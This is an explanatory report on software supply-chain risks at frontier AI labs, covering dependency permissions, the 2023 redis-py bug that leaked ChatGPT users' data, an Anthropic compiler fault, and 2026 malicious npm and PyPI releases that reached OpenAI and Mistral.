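# Third-party software dependencies at frontier AI labs: risks to model weights, user data and training pipelines

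## What AI labs build on and what a dependency can reach

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, write only part of the software they run. ChatGPT and Claude rely on databases, web frameworks, numerical libraries and cluster managers that other people wrote. Much of this software is open source, so anyone may read, copy and reuse the code. A dependency is third-party software that a program needs to build or run. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so an engineer who installs one library may receive dozens more, called transitive dependencies, that nobody at the company chose. Most of them come from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python code or npm for JavaScript code.

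The build pipeline, which engineers often call CI/CD, is the automated system that tests, builds, signs and publishes their code. It also downloads and runs dependencies, so third-party code executes on build machines as well as on developers' laptops and the servers that users reach. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), a study of npm and PyPI, describes how npm lets a package run its own scripts during installation. The feature exists for tasks such as compiling code for the machine it is being installed on, but an attacker can use it to run a malicious script before the developer has had a chance to look at the package.

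### Why a library has its host's permissions

When a program loads a library, the library's code runs in the same process as the program's own code, with the same user account and memory. Operating systems grant permissions to processes and accounts, so the library gets the same permissions as the program. If a web server can read a file of passwords and open connections to the internet, so can the small library it uses to format dates. Python adds no restrictions of its own that would prevent this.

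Most libraries need very little of that power. *ZTD_JAVA* (2023), a study of Java software, estimated that at most 33% of popular libraries in Java's main registry need direct access to files, 12% to the network and 9% to the shell, which lets a program start other programs. The study also monitored nine running applications with 103 dependencies between them. Up to 46 of the dependencies could reach the file system, but only four read a file and one wrote to one. Fifteen could run shell commands, but none did. A model server has to read enormous files of weights, so these percentages will not apply to it, but its libraries probably also have far more access than they need.

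The real security boundaries are between processes and between machines. A database or cache is also third-party software, but it usually runs as a separate program, so a flaw in it exposes what it holds and not the web server's memory. What a dependency can reach depends on which process it runs in, what that process holds, and what else that process can log in to. Its popularity and size are poor indicators of its reach.

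### What the labs have disclosed

The serving stack is the software that loads a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and answers users' requests. Labs have named little of it beyond the bottom layer, Kubernetes, an open-source system that places programs on machines and restarts them when they fail. OpenAI wrote in *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, its post-mortem on a December 2024 outage, that it operates hundreds of Kubernetes clusters and uses them for inference, the running of a trained model. ZenML, a software vendor, summarised a 2026 talk in which OpenAI engineers described serving ChatGPT from Google's data centres, also on Kubernetes. According to AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads*, Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes and moves capacity between different kinds of AI work within that one environment. xAI's *Announcing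 Grok* (2023) listed Kubernetes, Rust (a programming language) and JAX (Google's framework for numerical computing) as the basis of a custom stack for training and inference.

OpenAI and AWS do not name the inference server, which is the component one would most want to know about because it is the program that holds the weights.

More is documented about the caching layer, the fast temporary storage that saves a service from fetching the same thing twice. After an outage in March 2023, OpenAI explained that it kept user information in Redis, an open-source cache, and that its Python server connected to Redis through a library named redis-py. The company added that it "would not have been able to scale ChatGPT without Redis." In *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users*, Zhang (2026), an OpenAI engineer, described the database behind the cache. A single PostgreSQL server takes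 all the writes, nearly 50 copies around the world answer reads, and an open-source program, PgBouncer, manages the connections. New workloads go to other systems such as Microsoft's Cosmos DB. A cache still answers most reads, but Zhang did not name the software, so it is unclear whether it is still Redis.

The best accounts of the training stack (the frameworks, schedulers and data tools used to train a model) are old. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) described training jobs that ran on Kubernetes and coordinated through MPI, a standard for passing messages between machines. OpenAI monitored them with the open-source tools Prometheus and Grafana. By 2022 OpenAI had rewritten its platform and chosen Ray, which spreads Python work over many machines, as the base for the distributed part. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, reported this from a conversation with Greg Brockman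 of OpenAI, who also discussed using Ray to train OpenAI's largest model. The trade publication BigDATAwire later wrote that OpenAI had used Ray to train the models behind ChatGPT. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who keeps a public list of what OpenAI has disclosed, says OpenAI used Ray for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that it is unclear whether OpenAI has trained with Ray since or ever used it for inference.

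Other labs' disclosures also go out of date. xAI named JAX in 2023, but Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reported Elon Musk's plan to train Grok 5 on an in-house replacement for it. LMSYS's *SGLang-Jax* (2025), a post explaining why the open-source inference server SGLang added support for JAX, lists Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and Apple as JAX users. The list is plausible, but it comes from SGLang's makers, not the labs. Anyscale gives more detail about Cohere, a smaller developer. It says Cohere trained with JAX and Ray together and used Ray to manage code dependencies across its machines, which means one dependency controlled the delivery of the others.

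All three stacks include monitoring agents, which run on every machine and collect logs and measurements. *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a case study from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, names several that OpenAI runs on each node, including Fluent Bit, the OpenTelemetry Collector and Datadog's agent. Together they feed a system that takes in more than nine petabytes of logs a day. ClickHouse, which makes the database that receives the logs, describes a cluster of 90 shards with two replicas each. OpenAI's outage in December 2024 shows how much such software can affect. The company rolled out a new telemetry service whose configuration made every node in each cluster send resource-intensive requests to the system that administers the cluster, and all of OpenAI's services degraded or failed for over four hours. No attacker was involved, and OpenAI did not say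 who had written the service.

### Vulnerabilities and malicious releases

A dependency can do harm through a vulnerability or a malicious release. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that can cause harm or that an attacker can exploit. A malicious release is a version of a package that an attacker has altered and published, usually under the package's real name. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of Python packages, distinguishes the two because known vulnerabilities enter software by accident, through the dependency paths of legitimate packages, and tools that detect malicious code will miss them.

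They also run on different clocks. A vulnerability can lie unnoticed for years. Earlier research that *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) cites found that maintainers fixed 40.86% of vulnerabilities only after the flaws had become public. A malicious release does its damage on arrival, and the registry often removes it within hours; the time during which anyone could download it is the exposure window. *AgentGuard* (2026) gives event-stream as the standard case, a popular package into which an attacker put code that could then spread to thousands of projects downstream. (Attackers also publish new packages under names that resemble trusted ones and wait for somebody to mistype.)

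The practical difficulty is that the remedies conflict. Prompt updating closes vulnerabilities, and it is also how malicious releases get in.

### Weights, user data and training pipelines

The weights of a large model take up a lot of space, and a thief needs nearly all of them. xAI published the weights of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, and *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) gives the download size as 318 gigabytes. If a short exchange with a chatbot takes two kilobytes of text, the download is as large as about 160 million exchanges. A lab can keep its master copies in a few well-guarded stores, though every group of machines that serves the model needs a working copy in memory. Because the weights are so large, an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system or how fast, hinders their theft far more than the theft of conversations.

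User data, by contrast, consists of small records stored in many places. A few megabytes can hold thousands of people's messages. In the system that Zhang described, one fact about a user could exist on the main database server, its standby, dozens of replicas and the cache, as well as in any logs that captured it, so no single safeguard protects every copy.

Someone who can change a lab's training code or data may do more harm than someone who can only read it, because the resulting model would behave differently from what its makers intended and might still pass their usual tests. OpenAI wrote in 2021 that its training jobs regularly saved checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and resumed from the last one after a failure. Many jobs read datasets and checkpoints directly from shared storage. An attacker with access to that storage could copy the partly trained model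 or, with write permission, alter everything trained afterwards. The clusters also had internet access, and OpenAI worried that its researchers could strain the sites hosting datasets and software packages by downloading them. Whether training clusters at any lab still have such open access to the internet is not public.

### The path of one chat request

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot. The question's route, described below, is a composite of common designs and not any lab's actual layout.

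The user's question travels encrypted over the internet to a web server. It is decrypted there or just before it arrives, so the server's software handles readable text. The web server's process contains a web framework, parsers, a database driver, a client library for the cache, and all of their dependencies. Any of that code can read the question and the token that proves the user has logged in. It can also read the requests of other users the process is serving at that moment, and the passwords the server uses to access the cache and the database. The model's weights are on other machines, where this code cannot read them.

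Next the web server looks up the user in the cache. This involves two pieces of third-party software, a client library and a cache server. The client library runs inside the web server and can read whatever the web server can. A bug in a library of this kind led ChatGPT to show some users other people's data in 2023. The cache server runs separately and receives the question only if the application stores it there, but it holds details of many users at once, including people who are not online.

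A gateway then picks the machine that will answer. Lockwood (2026) describes Envoy, a widely used gateway program, as a proxy that manages traffic, balances load and enforces authentication. (OpenAI's disclosed use of Envoy is for routing logs, not chats.) Questions and answers both pass through the gateway, so code inside it can read them for every user whose traffic it carries. A gateway stores little for long, but it tends to hold keys for the services behind it, which makes it a more valuable target than its routing role suggests.

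The request finally reaches the inference server, which breaks the text into tokens, runs the model and streams back the answer. The server's numerical framework, tokeniser and GPU libraries share a process, or a small group of processes, with the weights. Code there can read the weights, or whatever part of them the machine holds, along with the user's question and the earlier conversation. It can also read other users' requests, because the server works on many at once to save money. Inference doesn't require the user's name or card number, and a careful design never sends them to the server. Logging agents run on each machine, and they can read the text of requests if a developer at any step has chosen to log it.

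Credentials such as passwords, access tokens and cloud keys give one system access to another, so they can let a compromised dependency reach well beyond its own process. A program normally keeps them in memory, in a file or in its environment settings, where any library it loads can find them. A compromised date-formatting library in a web server has no direct access to the weights. But if the server's account holds a key to the storage where the weights are kept, an attacker who steals that key can use it from anywhere, long after an engineer has deleted the library. Build pipelines are a particular concern because they often hold the keys for publishing software.

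In October 2026 an attacker published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a gateway popular with AI developers. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins on Amazon's cloud to find out which AI models the accounts could use. For this, LiteLLM only had to be running somewhere that held a key to Amazon's systems, even if it was running outside them.

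### The available evidence

Evidence on these dependencies comes from several kinds of source, which cover different things. In incident reports, labs can explain a failure in more detail than any outsider, but each lab decides what to report and how much. Maintainers of a compromised package can usually say how the attacker got in and how long the exposure lasted, but they seldom know who installed the bad version. Security researchers demonstrate that a flaw exists and what it would allow, but this doesn't show that anyone has used it. Measurement studies count dependencies and known vulnerabilities across public code. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), for example, mapped the links between applications, models, datasets and libraries. Build experiments test whether a defence works and what resources it requires. Threat models set out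 experts' judgements about what a capable attacker could do, rather than records of events.

Little published research looks directly at a frontier lab's own software. According to Lockwood, OpenAI keeps its code in a private monorepo, a single repository for the whole company, which studies of public repositories cannot cover. Outsiders learn about the labs' stacks mostly from reports on outages that users had noticed, engineering posts that also advertise jobs, and suppliers' publicity about well-known customers. In these accounts, OpenAI, AWS and xAI name some large components but give no inventory of packages and versions. Without an inventory, an outsider who learns of a malicious release usually cannot tell whether a lab installed it unless the lab says so.

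## A caching bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's data

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to redis-py, the open-source library that connected its Python server to its Redis cache. The library's maintainers fixed the bug long ago, but the incident is still worth studying because OpenAI explained it in unusual detail, and because a library flaw and an ordinary server change exposed user data without an attacker.

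OpenAI's account of the harm grew during the week. On Monday a spokesperson said that users could see the titles of other people's chats but not the substance, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Shut Down ChatGPT to Fix Bug Exposing User Chat Titles* (2023). On Wednesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "a small percentage of users" could see titles, in a statement reprinted in TechRadar's *It wasn't just you, ChatGPT just fixed a 'significant' bug* (2023). OpenAI's post-mortem on Friday said that the first message of a new conversation might also have appeared in someone else's history, if both users were active around the same time. Other users might also have seen some paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers' names, email addresses, payment addresses, card types, card expiry dates and the last four digits of their card numbers. Full card numbers were never exposed.

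According to the post-mortem, payment details may have been visible for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time that Monday. This is its only figure for the scale of the exposure. It leaves out people who used ChatGPT for free, and it leaves out the chat titles, for which OpenAI published no count. OpenAI also didn't say how many subscribers were active. If 100,000 were active, the figure would mean 1,200 people.

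OpenAI believed that the number of people whose details someone else saw was "extremely low". To see another person's details, a subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email, or visit the subscription page in ChatGPT during those nine hours. The emails contained only the card type and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI said both kinds of exposure could also have happened before 20 March, but it had not confirmed any cases.

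### How one user's reply reached another

OpenAI's Redis cache, which held copies of users' details, was spread over several machines. Opening a new network connection for every lookup would waste time, so redis-py keeps a shared pool of open connections. Server code borrows a connection, sends a request, reads the reply and returns the connection to the pool.

On each connection, requests and replies form separate queues. Redis answers requests in order, but its replies don't identify the request they answer, so the library matches them by position. This works as long as the code that sends a request also collects the reply.

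OpenAI's server used asyncio, a part of Python that lets one process serve many users by switching to other work while it waits. A server of this kind can also cancel work that is waiting, for instance because a time limit has run out or the user has closed the page. Suppose that Amina and Jonas both subscribe to ChatGPT Plus:

1. The server borrows a connection and asks the cache for Amina's account details.
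2. Before the reply comes back, the server cancels the request. The library returns the connection to the pool, although Amina's details are still on their way.
3. Jonas opens the subscription page. The server happens to borrow the same connection and asks for Jonas's details.
4. The first reply waiting on the connection is Amina's. The library passes it on as the answer, and Jonas sees Amina's name, email address and the last digits of Amina's card.

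Jonas's own details are now left over for the next caller. *Off by 1*, a report that the developer drago-balto posted on the library's public issue tracker, showed with a short test program that a connection could stay in this state. After one cancelled request, each later request received the answer to the one before it.

In most cases the user got an error and had to try again. A server requests many kinds of data from its cache, and it cannot use a number where it expects text. *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*, a GitHub discussion of the same fault in the non-asyncio part of redis-py, describes a typical case in which the library tried to read a whole number left over from an earlier command as the text reply to a later one. Data could leak only if the leftover reply was of the type that the next request expected. Amina's account details have the same fields as Jonas's, so the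 server could not detect the mix-up from their format. The kinds of data that the server fetched most often were probably the most likely to leak, since two requests for the same kind would more often follow each other.

### The library's bug and OpenAI's server change

The faulty code was already in redis-py before 20 March. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI "inadvertently introduced a change" to its own server that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which gave every connection a small chance of returning the wrong data. OpenAI didn't explain what the change was. If the times in its status log, *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), are in UTC, OpenAI posted its first public notice of a problem at 9:41 a.m. Pacific time, more than eight and a half hours after the change.

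On Wednesday, Altman blamed "a bug in an open source library". He was right about where the faulty code was, because cancellations could not have mixed up users if redis-py had closed the interrupted connection. Other companies had trouble with the same kind of fault. In the GitHub discussion, an engineer at Lyft recalled that a server in the company's bike and scooter business would break after perhaps a day, and that colleagues often just shut it down and moved on. The engineer eventually pinned an older version of the library and wrote a test to stop anyone from upgrading it without thinking.

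Altman's phrase leaves out OpenAI's part in the failure. The fault had probably been rare until OpenAI's change made it much more frequent, and OpenAI's server used whatever the cache returned without checking whose data it was. The hazard was also public. In a GitHub discussion that began in December 2022, one participant pointed out that the problem had already come back twice, in versions 3.0 and 4.2. Some developers wanted a connection to close itself after any interruption, but the contributor who had removed that safeguard wanted to leave the decision to the code using the connection. The same contributor conceded that adequate tests would probably have caught the regression, and that the library had few of them. Six weeks before ChatGPT's failure, merunes-goldman (2023) reported in *Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations* that cancelling certain asyncio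 requests made later ones hang.

Blaming OpenAI for missing these warnings would be harsh, because they described errors and hangs, not leaks of personal data, and few companies can follow every discussion about every library they use. The missing check in its own server is a fairer criticism. Caches hold many people's records, so a mix-up between them is foreseeable even if nobody can predict which bug will cause it.

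### An incomplete patch and a check on ownership

OpenAI sent the maintainers a patch as soon as it identified the bug, and they released new versions within days. The post-mortem described the bug as fixed. A day later, drago-balto reported in *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open* that the fix in version 4.5.3 was partial. It protected pipelines, in which a program sends several commands together, but cancelling a single command could still leave a reply behind.

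The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) therefore has two entries for what most people would call one bug. NVD's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) was a response to the reports about ChatGPT and covers the first fix. NVD's *CVE-2023-28859 Detail* covers the leak that remained until versions 4.4.4 and 4.5.4. Both flaws could send one user's data to another, but the government's analysts rated the possible loss of confidentiality as low for the first and high for the second. A company that promptly updated to 4.5.3 but no further would still have been exposed, and it is not public whether OpenAI was in that position.

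Besides the patch, OpenAI added checks that data returned from the cache matches the user requesting it. It tested the fix extensively and searched its logs to make sure that messages were available only to the correct user. It also combined several sources of data to identify which subscribers to notify. It improved its logging to detect any recurrence and strengthened the Redis cluster to make connection errors less likely under extreme load.

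The ownership check is the most valuable of these because it does not depend on the library being correct. OpenAI published no code for it, but in the usual design, each cached record includes its owner's user ID. Before using a record, the server compares that ID with the logged-in user's. If they differ, it discards the record and queries the database. In the example, the server would have received a record marked as Amina's while serving Jonas, and Jonas would have noticed a short delay at most. The check would have worked just as well after the incomplete patch, or with a different bug in another library. The server can also alert engineers to each mismatch, so they need not wait for users to complain.

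The server has to learn who is logged in from somewhere other than the cache, such as a signed login token. Otherwise the same mix-up could give it the wrong identity together with the wrong record, and the two would match. The check also protects only against accidents. A malicious release of redis-py would run inside the server's process and could copy every record that passed through it. (Nor would the check stop timing leaks from shared prompt caches, in which an attacker learns something from how quickly the service responds.)

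### How far outsiders can verify OpenAI's account

Only OpenAI could have explained most of this, because the rise in cancellations and its cause were visible only inside the company's systems. Without the post-mortem, an outsider who knew about the redis-py bug could not have said why it affected ChatGPT that morning. The explanation of the library bug is better supported, because the code is public and drago-balto reproduced the fault without access to OpenAI.

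The 1.2% figure has no such support. OpenAI calculated it from its own data, and it improved its logging after the incident "to identify when this is happening", which suggests that the earlier logs had not recorded the mix-ups directly. The start of the nine-hour window is also uncertain. The second NVD entry lists versions of redis-py from 4.2.0 onwards as affected, so if OpenAI was already using one of them, a few leaks before that Monday are quite plausible. Still, OpenAI corrected its first statement in a way that made it look worse, which is some reason to trust the post-mortem. An independent audit would be a stronger reason, but OpenAI did not publish one.

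### The Italian case

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried to get information that OpenAI had chosen not to publish. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) explains that the regulator opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports of the bug. The inquiry soon widened to ChatGPT's legal basis for training on personal data, the accuracy of its answers and its lack of age checks. On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It sent OpenAI questions about the breach itself on 4 April, and on 11 April it suspended the order, subject to conditions.

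In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment on OpenAI's challenge, lists the charges. Only one, that OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante of the breach, concerned the redis-py incident. The others were about training data, the privacy policy, age verification and an earlier information campaign. None was about the choice of library or the change to the server. Under European data protection law, the company that decides how personal data is used must report a breach, even if someone else wrote the software that failed.

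The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante lacked jurisdiction. A company with a single establishment in the EU normally answers to the regulator of the country where that establishment is. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, about nine months before the Garante decided the case. The Garante argued that it kept its authority over violations completed before that recognition, but the judge held that any case still without a final decision should have moved to Ireland.

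Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says that the ruling "overturns the substance" of the Garante's decision, but the judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which concerned jurisdiction. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, follows the ruling more closely, concluding that the allegations remain open and that the Irish regulator will presumably deal with them. The ruling therefore does not decide whether OpenAI broke the law by not notifying the Garante.

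Gupta's *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, an entry in a directory of technology fines, puts the number of Italian users affected by the breach at about 440. The entry gets the date of the annulment wrong, so the number needs to be confirmed by a better source.

### A compiler fault at Anthropic

A faulty dependency can also damage a service without revealing anyone's data. In late summer 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's status log entry *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, when it published a post-mortem.

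The trade publication InfoQ (2025) reported that the post-mortem described three overlapping faults. The first was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The second was a server misconfiguration that corrupted some of the output of three Claude models. Only the third came from a dependency, a hidden bug in XLA:TPU, the compiler that turns numerical programs into instructions for Google's AI chips (TPUs). The bug affected requests to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

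A language model gives every possible next token a score, and an operation called top-k picks the tokens with the highest scores. Engineers sometimes use an approximate version because it is faster. The compiler translated that version incorrectly, so a program could pick the wrong tokens even though its source code was correct.

An ownership check would not have helped here, because the harm came from the content of the answers rather than from who received them. Such faults are also harder to notice, since a badly chosen word looks like an ordinary model error, while a stranger's email address on a subscription page is obviously wrong. Anthropic was running Claude on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips as well as Google's, and the three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. To find a compiler fault like this one,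 engineers would need to run the same calculation on another kind of chip, or with a slower, exact version of the operation, and compare the results.

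## Malicious packages that reached OpenAI and Mistral

Twice in the spring of 2026, OpenAI found that its machines had run malicious releases of popular JavaScript packages. Many companies install these packages, and OpenAI happened to do so while the malicious releases were available. The second attack also reached Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and spread into packages that Mistral publishes for its customers.

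### The Axios release in a signing workflow

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web. On 31 March 2026, attackers who had hijacked a developer's account published two infected versions of it, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), an article from the unrelated news site Axios. Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group. The Hacker News (2026) gave the period of danger as 00:21 to 03:29 UTC and described the malware as a trojan that gives attackers remote access to a machine. The number of victims is unclear, but SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Huntress had found signs of compromise on 135 machines.

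OpenAI's automated workflow for signing macOS apps downloaded and ran the malicious Axios release, according to *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The workflow had access to the certificate and other material used to sign the ChatGPT desktop app, two versions of the coding tool Codex, and the browser Atlas.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, citing when the malicious code ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps and "other mitigating factors". The reasoning is plausible, because a pipeline can withhold a secret until the step that needs it, and code that finishes running before then cannot steal it. But OpenAI published no timeline of the job, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The company treated the certificate as stolen anyway and replaced it.

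In 2023, Altman blamed an open-source library for ChatGPT's data leak. This time, OpenAI said the root cause was its own misconfiguration of a GitHub workflow, and named two faults. GitHub workflows can use steps, called actions, from other people's repositories. OpenAI's workflow referred to one action by a floating tag, which the action's maintainers can move to newer code, instead of a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code. The workflow also had no release-age delay, a rule that refuses any package version published less than a set time ago. The exposure window was about three hours, so a one-day delay would have kept this release out.

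It is less clear how much the floating tag mattered. A commit hash would have kept the action's own code from changing, but the action could still have fetched the newest Axios if its dependency list allowed it. OpenAI did not describe that list.

### What a code-signing certificate does

A code-signing certificate lets a computer check who made a program and whether anyone has changed it since. Apple issues the certificate to a developer, who keeps a matching private key. To sign an app, the developer's build system computes a short fingerprint of the app's files and signs it with the key. When somebody opens the app, macOS computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the files, but a thief who has the developer's key can sign a different app that will pass.

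With OpenAI's key, an attacker could build a fake ChatGPT app that recorded everything its users typed, and a Mac would identify OpenAI as the maker. The attacker would still have to persuade people to install it, and OpenAI warned users about installers sent through emails, advertisements and third-party download sites. The key alone would not let an attacker replace the app on OpenAI's download page or access stored conversations or model weights.

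Apple also requires notarisation, in which developers submit each app for an automated scan before distributing it. OpenAI stopped all new notarisation under the old certificate, so macOS would block a newly made fake app unless the user overrode the warning.

This allowed OpenAI to delay revoking the certificate. Revocation would also have stopped people from downloading or first opening genuine apps signed with it, so the company waited until 8 May, four weeks after its announcement, and asked Mac users to update before then. The delay slightly increased the risk to users who overrode warnings, but immediate revocation would have broken apps for many more people. OpenAI told businesses that allow only approved apps, and that recognised its apps by the certificate's fingerprint, to update their settings.

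### Two employee devices in May

On 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. Attackers had hijacked the release process of TanStack, a collection of free tools for building user interfaces. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TanStack is downloaded over 177 million times a week and attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The malware, a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud, collected developers' passwords and keys and could spread on its own by publishing infected versions of other packages.

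OpenAI published *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) two days later. The malware had run on two employees' devices and accessed some of the internal source code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI said that "only limited credential material" had been taken from the repositories, and no other information or code. It did not say how many repositories were accessed or what the credentials were for.

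The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on iOS, macOS and Windows, and also Android, according to the Q&A below the announcement. OpenAI never said whether the malware had taken them. It replaced them all as a precaution, and Mac users had to update again by 12 June. The macOS certificate OpenAI introduced after the Axios incident lasted about two months.

In March, the certificate was at risk because the pipeline needed it to sign apps. In May, the certificates were in repositories that two employees' devices could access, so any package running on those devices could access them too. This is harder to justify, because an engineer can work on an app without being able to sign it for release. OpenAI did not explain why the certificates were kept there.

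After the Axios incident, OpenAI began tightening the protection of credentials in its build pipeline, configuring package managers to refuse very new releases, and adding software to check where new packages came from and how they were built. It was still rolling out these defences in phases when the TanStack attack came. The two devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI said "would have prevented the download".

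Forty-one days passed between the malicious Axios release and the discovery of the TanStack attack. A large company cannot change every machine at once, and it made sense to start with the build pipelines after an incident in one. However, developers' laptops constantly install packages and are logged in to many internal systems, and adding a release-age delay takes only a small change to a package manager's settings. OpenAI did not disclose how many other devices still lacked the delay. The company was unlucky if only a handful did, but if most did, the malware would probably have reached somebody.

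### How much "no evidence" can support

In April, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. Its May statement was almost identical but replaced "our systems" with "our production systems", meaning those that run the live services. The broader wording would have been hard to defend in May, because malware had run on two employees' devices and taken credentials from OpenAI's repositories. Neither announcement mentions model weights or training clusters. Weights are presumably part of the company's intellectual property, but it is unclear whether OpenAI counts a training cluster as a production system.

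OpenAI's findings about its apps are easier to establish than its finding on user data. Every notarisation goes through Apple, so malware on OpenAI's machines could not have erased the record. OpenAI reviewed all notarisations under the affected certificates and found no unexpected ones. It could also compare its published apps with the versions it had meant to publish. The finding on user data depends on what OpenAI's logs recorded and on whether the investigators looked in the right places. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm after each attack, which adds some support, but its announcements did not name the firm or include a report from it.

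OpenAI made its statement about the Axios release after ten days and its statement about TanStack two days after the attack became public, but a thief can hold on to stolen credentials for much longer before using them. OpenAI dealt with this risk by changing every credential in the affected repositories. That would protect it even if the investigators had missed something, unless someone had already used a stolen credential unnoticed.

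CrowdSec (2026), a security company, announced that it had learned on 16 September that somebody had copied its private source code in May. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported that the intruder had copied about 170 private repositories through a former employee's account, using an access token linked to the TanStack attack. In July, CrowdSec could have truthfully said that it had no evidence of a theft. There is no sign that OpenAI missed anything similar, but its two-day investigation could not have ruled that out.

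### Mistral's own packages

Customers install Mistral's client packages so that their programs can send requests to its models. In May the worm used these packages to spread. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the attack involved one developer's device, and the worm published malicious versions of three npm packages and one PyPI package.

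The npm releases were harmless because the attackers had mistakenly made them refer to a file that did not exist, so the malicious code could not start. npm offered them for just over three hours, from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 the next morning, according to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The PyPI release did work, running on Linux machines as soon as a program loaded the package and searching common locations for credentials. It appeared shortly after midnight UTC on 12 May and was gone before 04:00. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that Mistral's public repository contains no source code or build record for this version, because whoever uploaded it had bypassed the company's normal release process.

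The direct victims of the PyPI release were Mistral's customers. A company that had installed it could lose keys to its own cloud accounts, even if Mistral itself was unharmed. Mistral told affected customers to clean their systems and replace every secret accessible from them. It also advised searching caches and container images, since a copy saved during those hours would remain after the package was removed from the registry. Mistral did not say how many customers had downloaded it. LiteLLM, the gateway project, was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads the client package.

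The harm to Mistral itself is harder to establish. Its advisory reports "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure", and the company closed its investigation on 14 May. But in a statement quoted by TechRadar, Mistral confirmed the attackers had compromised a codebase management system, which the advisory does not mention. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were safe.

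TeamPCP claimed to have much more, offering about 450 of Mistral's repositories for $25,000 and threatening to release them free if nobody bought them within a week. The group had an incentive to exaggerate what it was selling, and Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reported that it had posted no samples or other proof, although the listed names looked like an AI company's internal projects, covering training, fine-tuning and inference.

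If the claim was accurate, the archive was about five gigabytes, or an average of 11 megabytes per repository. That average is reasonable for source code, but the archive was too small to contain a large model, since Grok-1's weights are about 60 times as large. Internal training and inference code could still help a competitor or someone looking for flaws to exploit.

A seller advertised Mistral's source code again on 17 September. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that the company denied anyone had broken into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) pointed out that the code on sale closely resembled the material from May. The denial could therefore be correct about September and still leave open how much the attackers took in the spring.

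Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reported that police arrested two Australians, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August and charged them as alleged leading members of TeamPCP. Australian police say the group compromised more than a thousand organisations and stole the credentials of over half a million users.

### Breaches at hosted services

An earlier OpenAI incident, easy to confuse with these, was a breach at a supplier in which no malicious code ran at OpenAI. OpenAI had used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how people used the website for its API (the interface through which developers' programs call its models). In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel's systems through a phishing text message, as SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reported, and exported a set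 of customer data.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the exposed data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. The data did not include chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 8 or 9 November, depending on the account, but OpenAI did not receive the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day, and stopped using Mixpanel.

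OpenAI first described the affected people as API users. On 19 December it added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had logged in to the developer site or sent requests to the help centre. The company said it had notified all of them at the time, so the correction changed only the public description.

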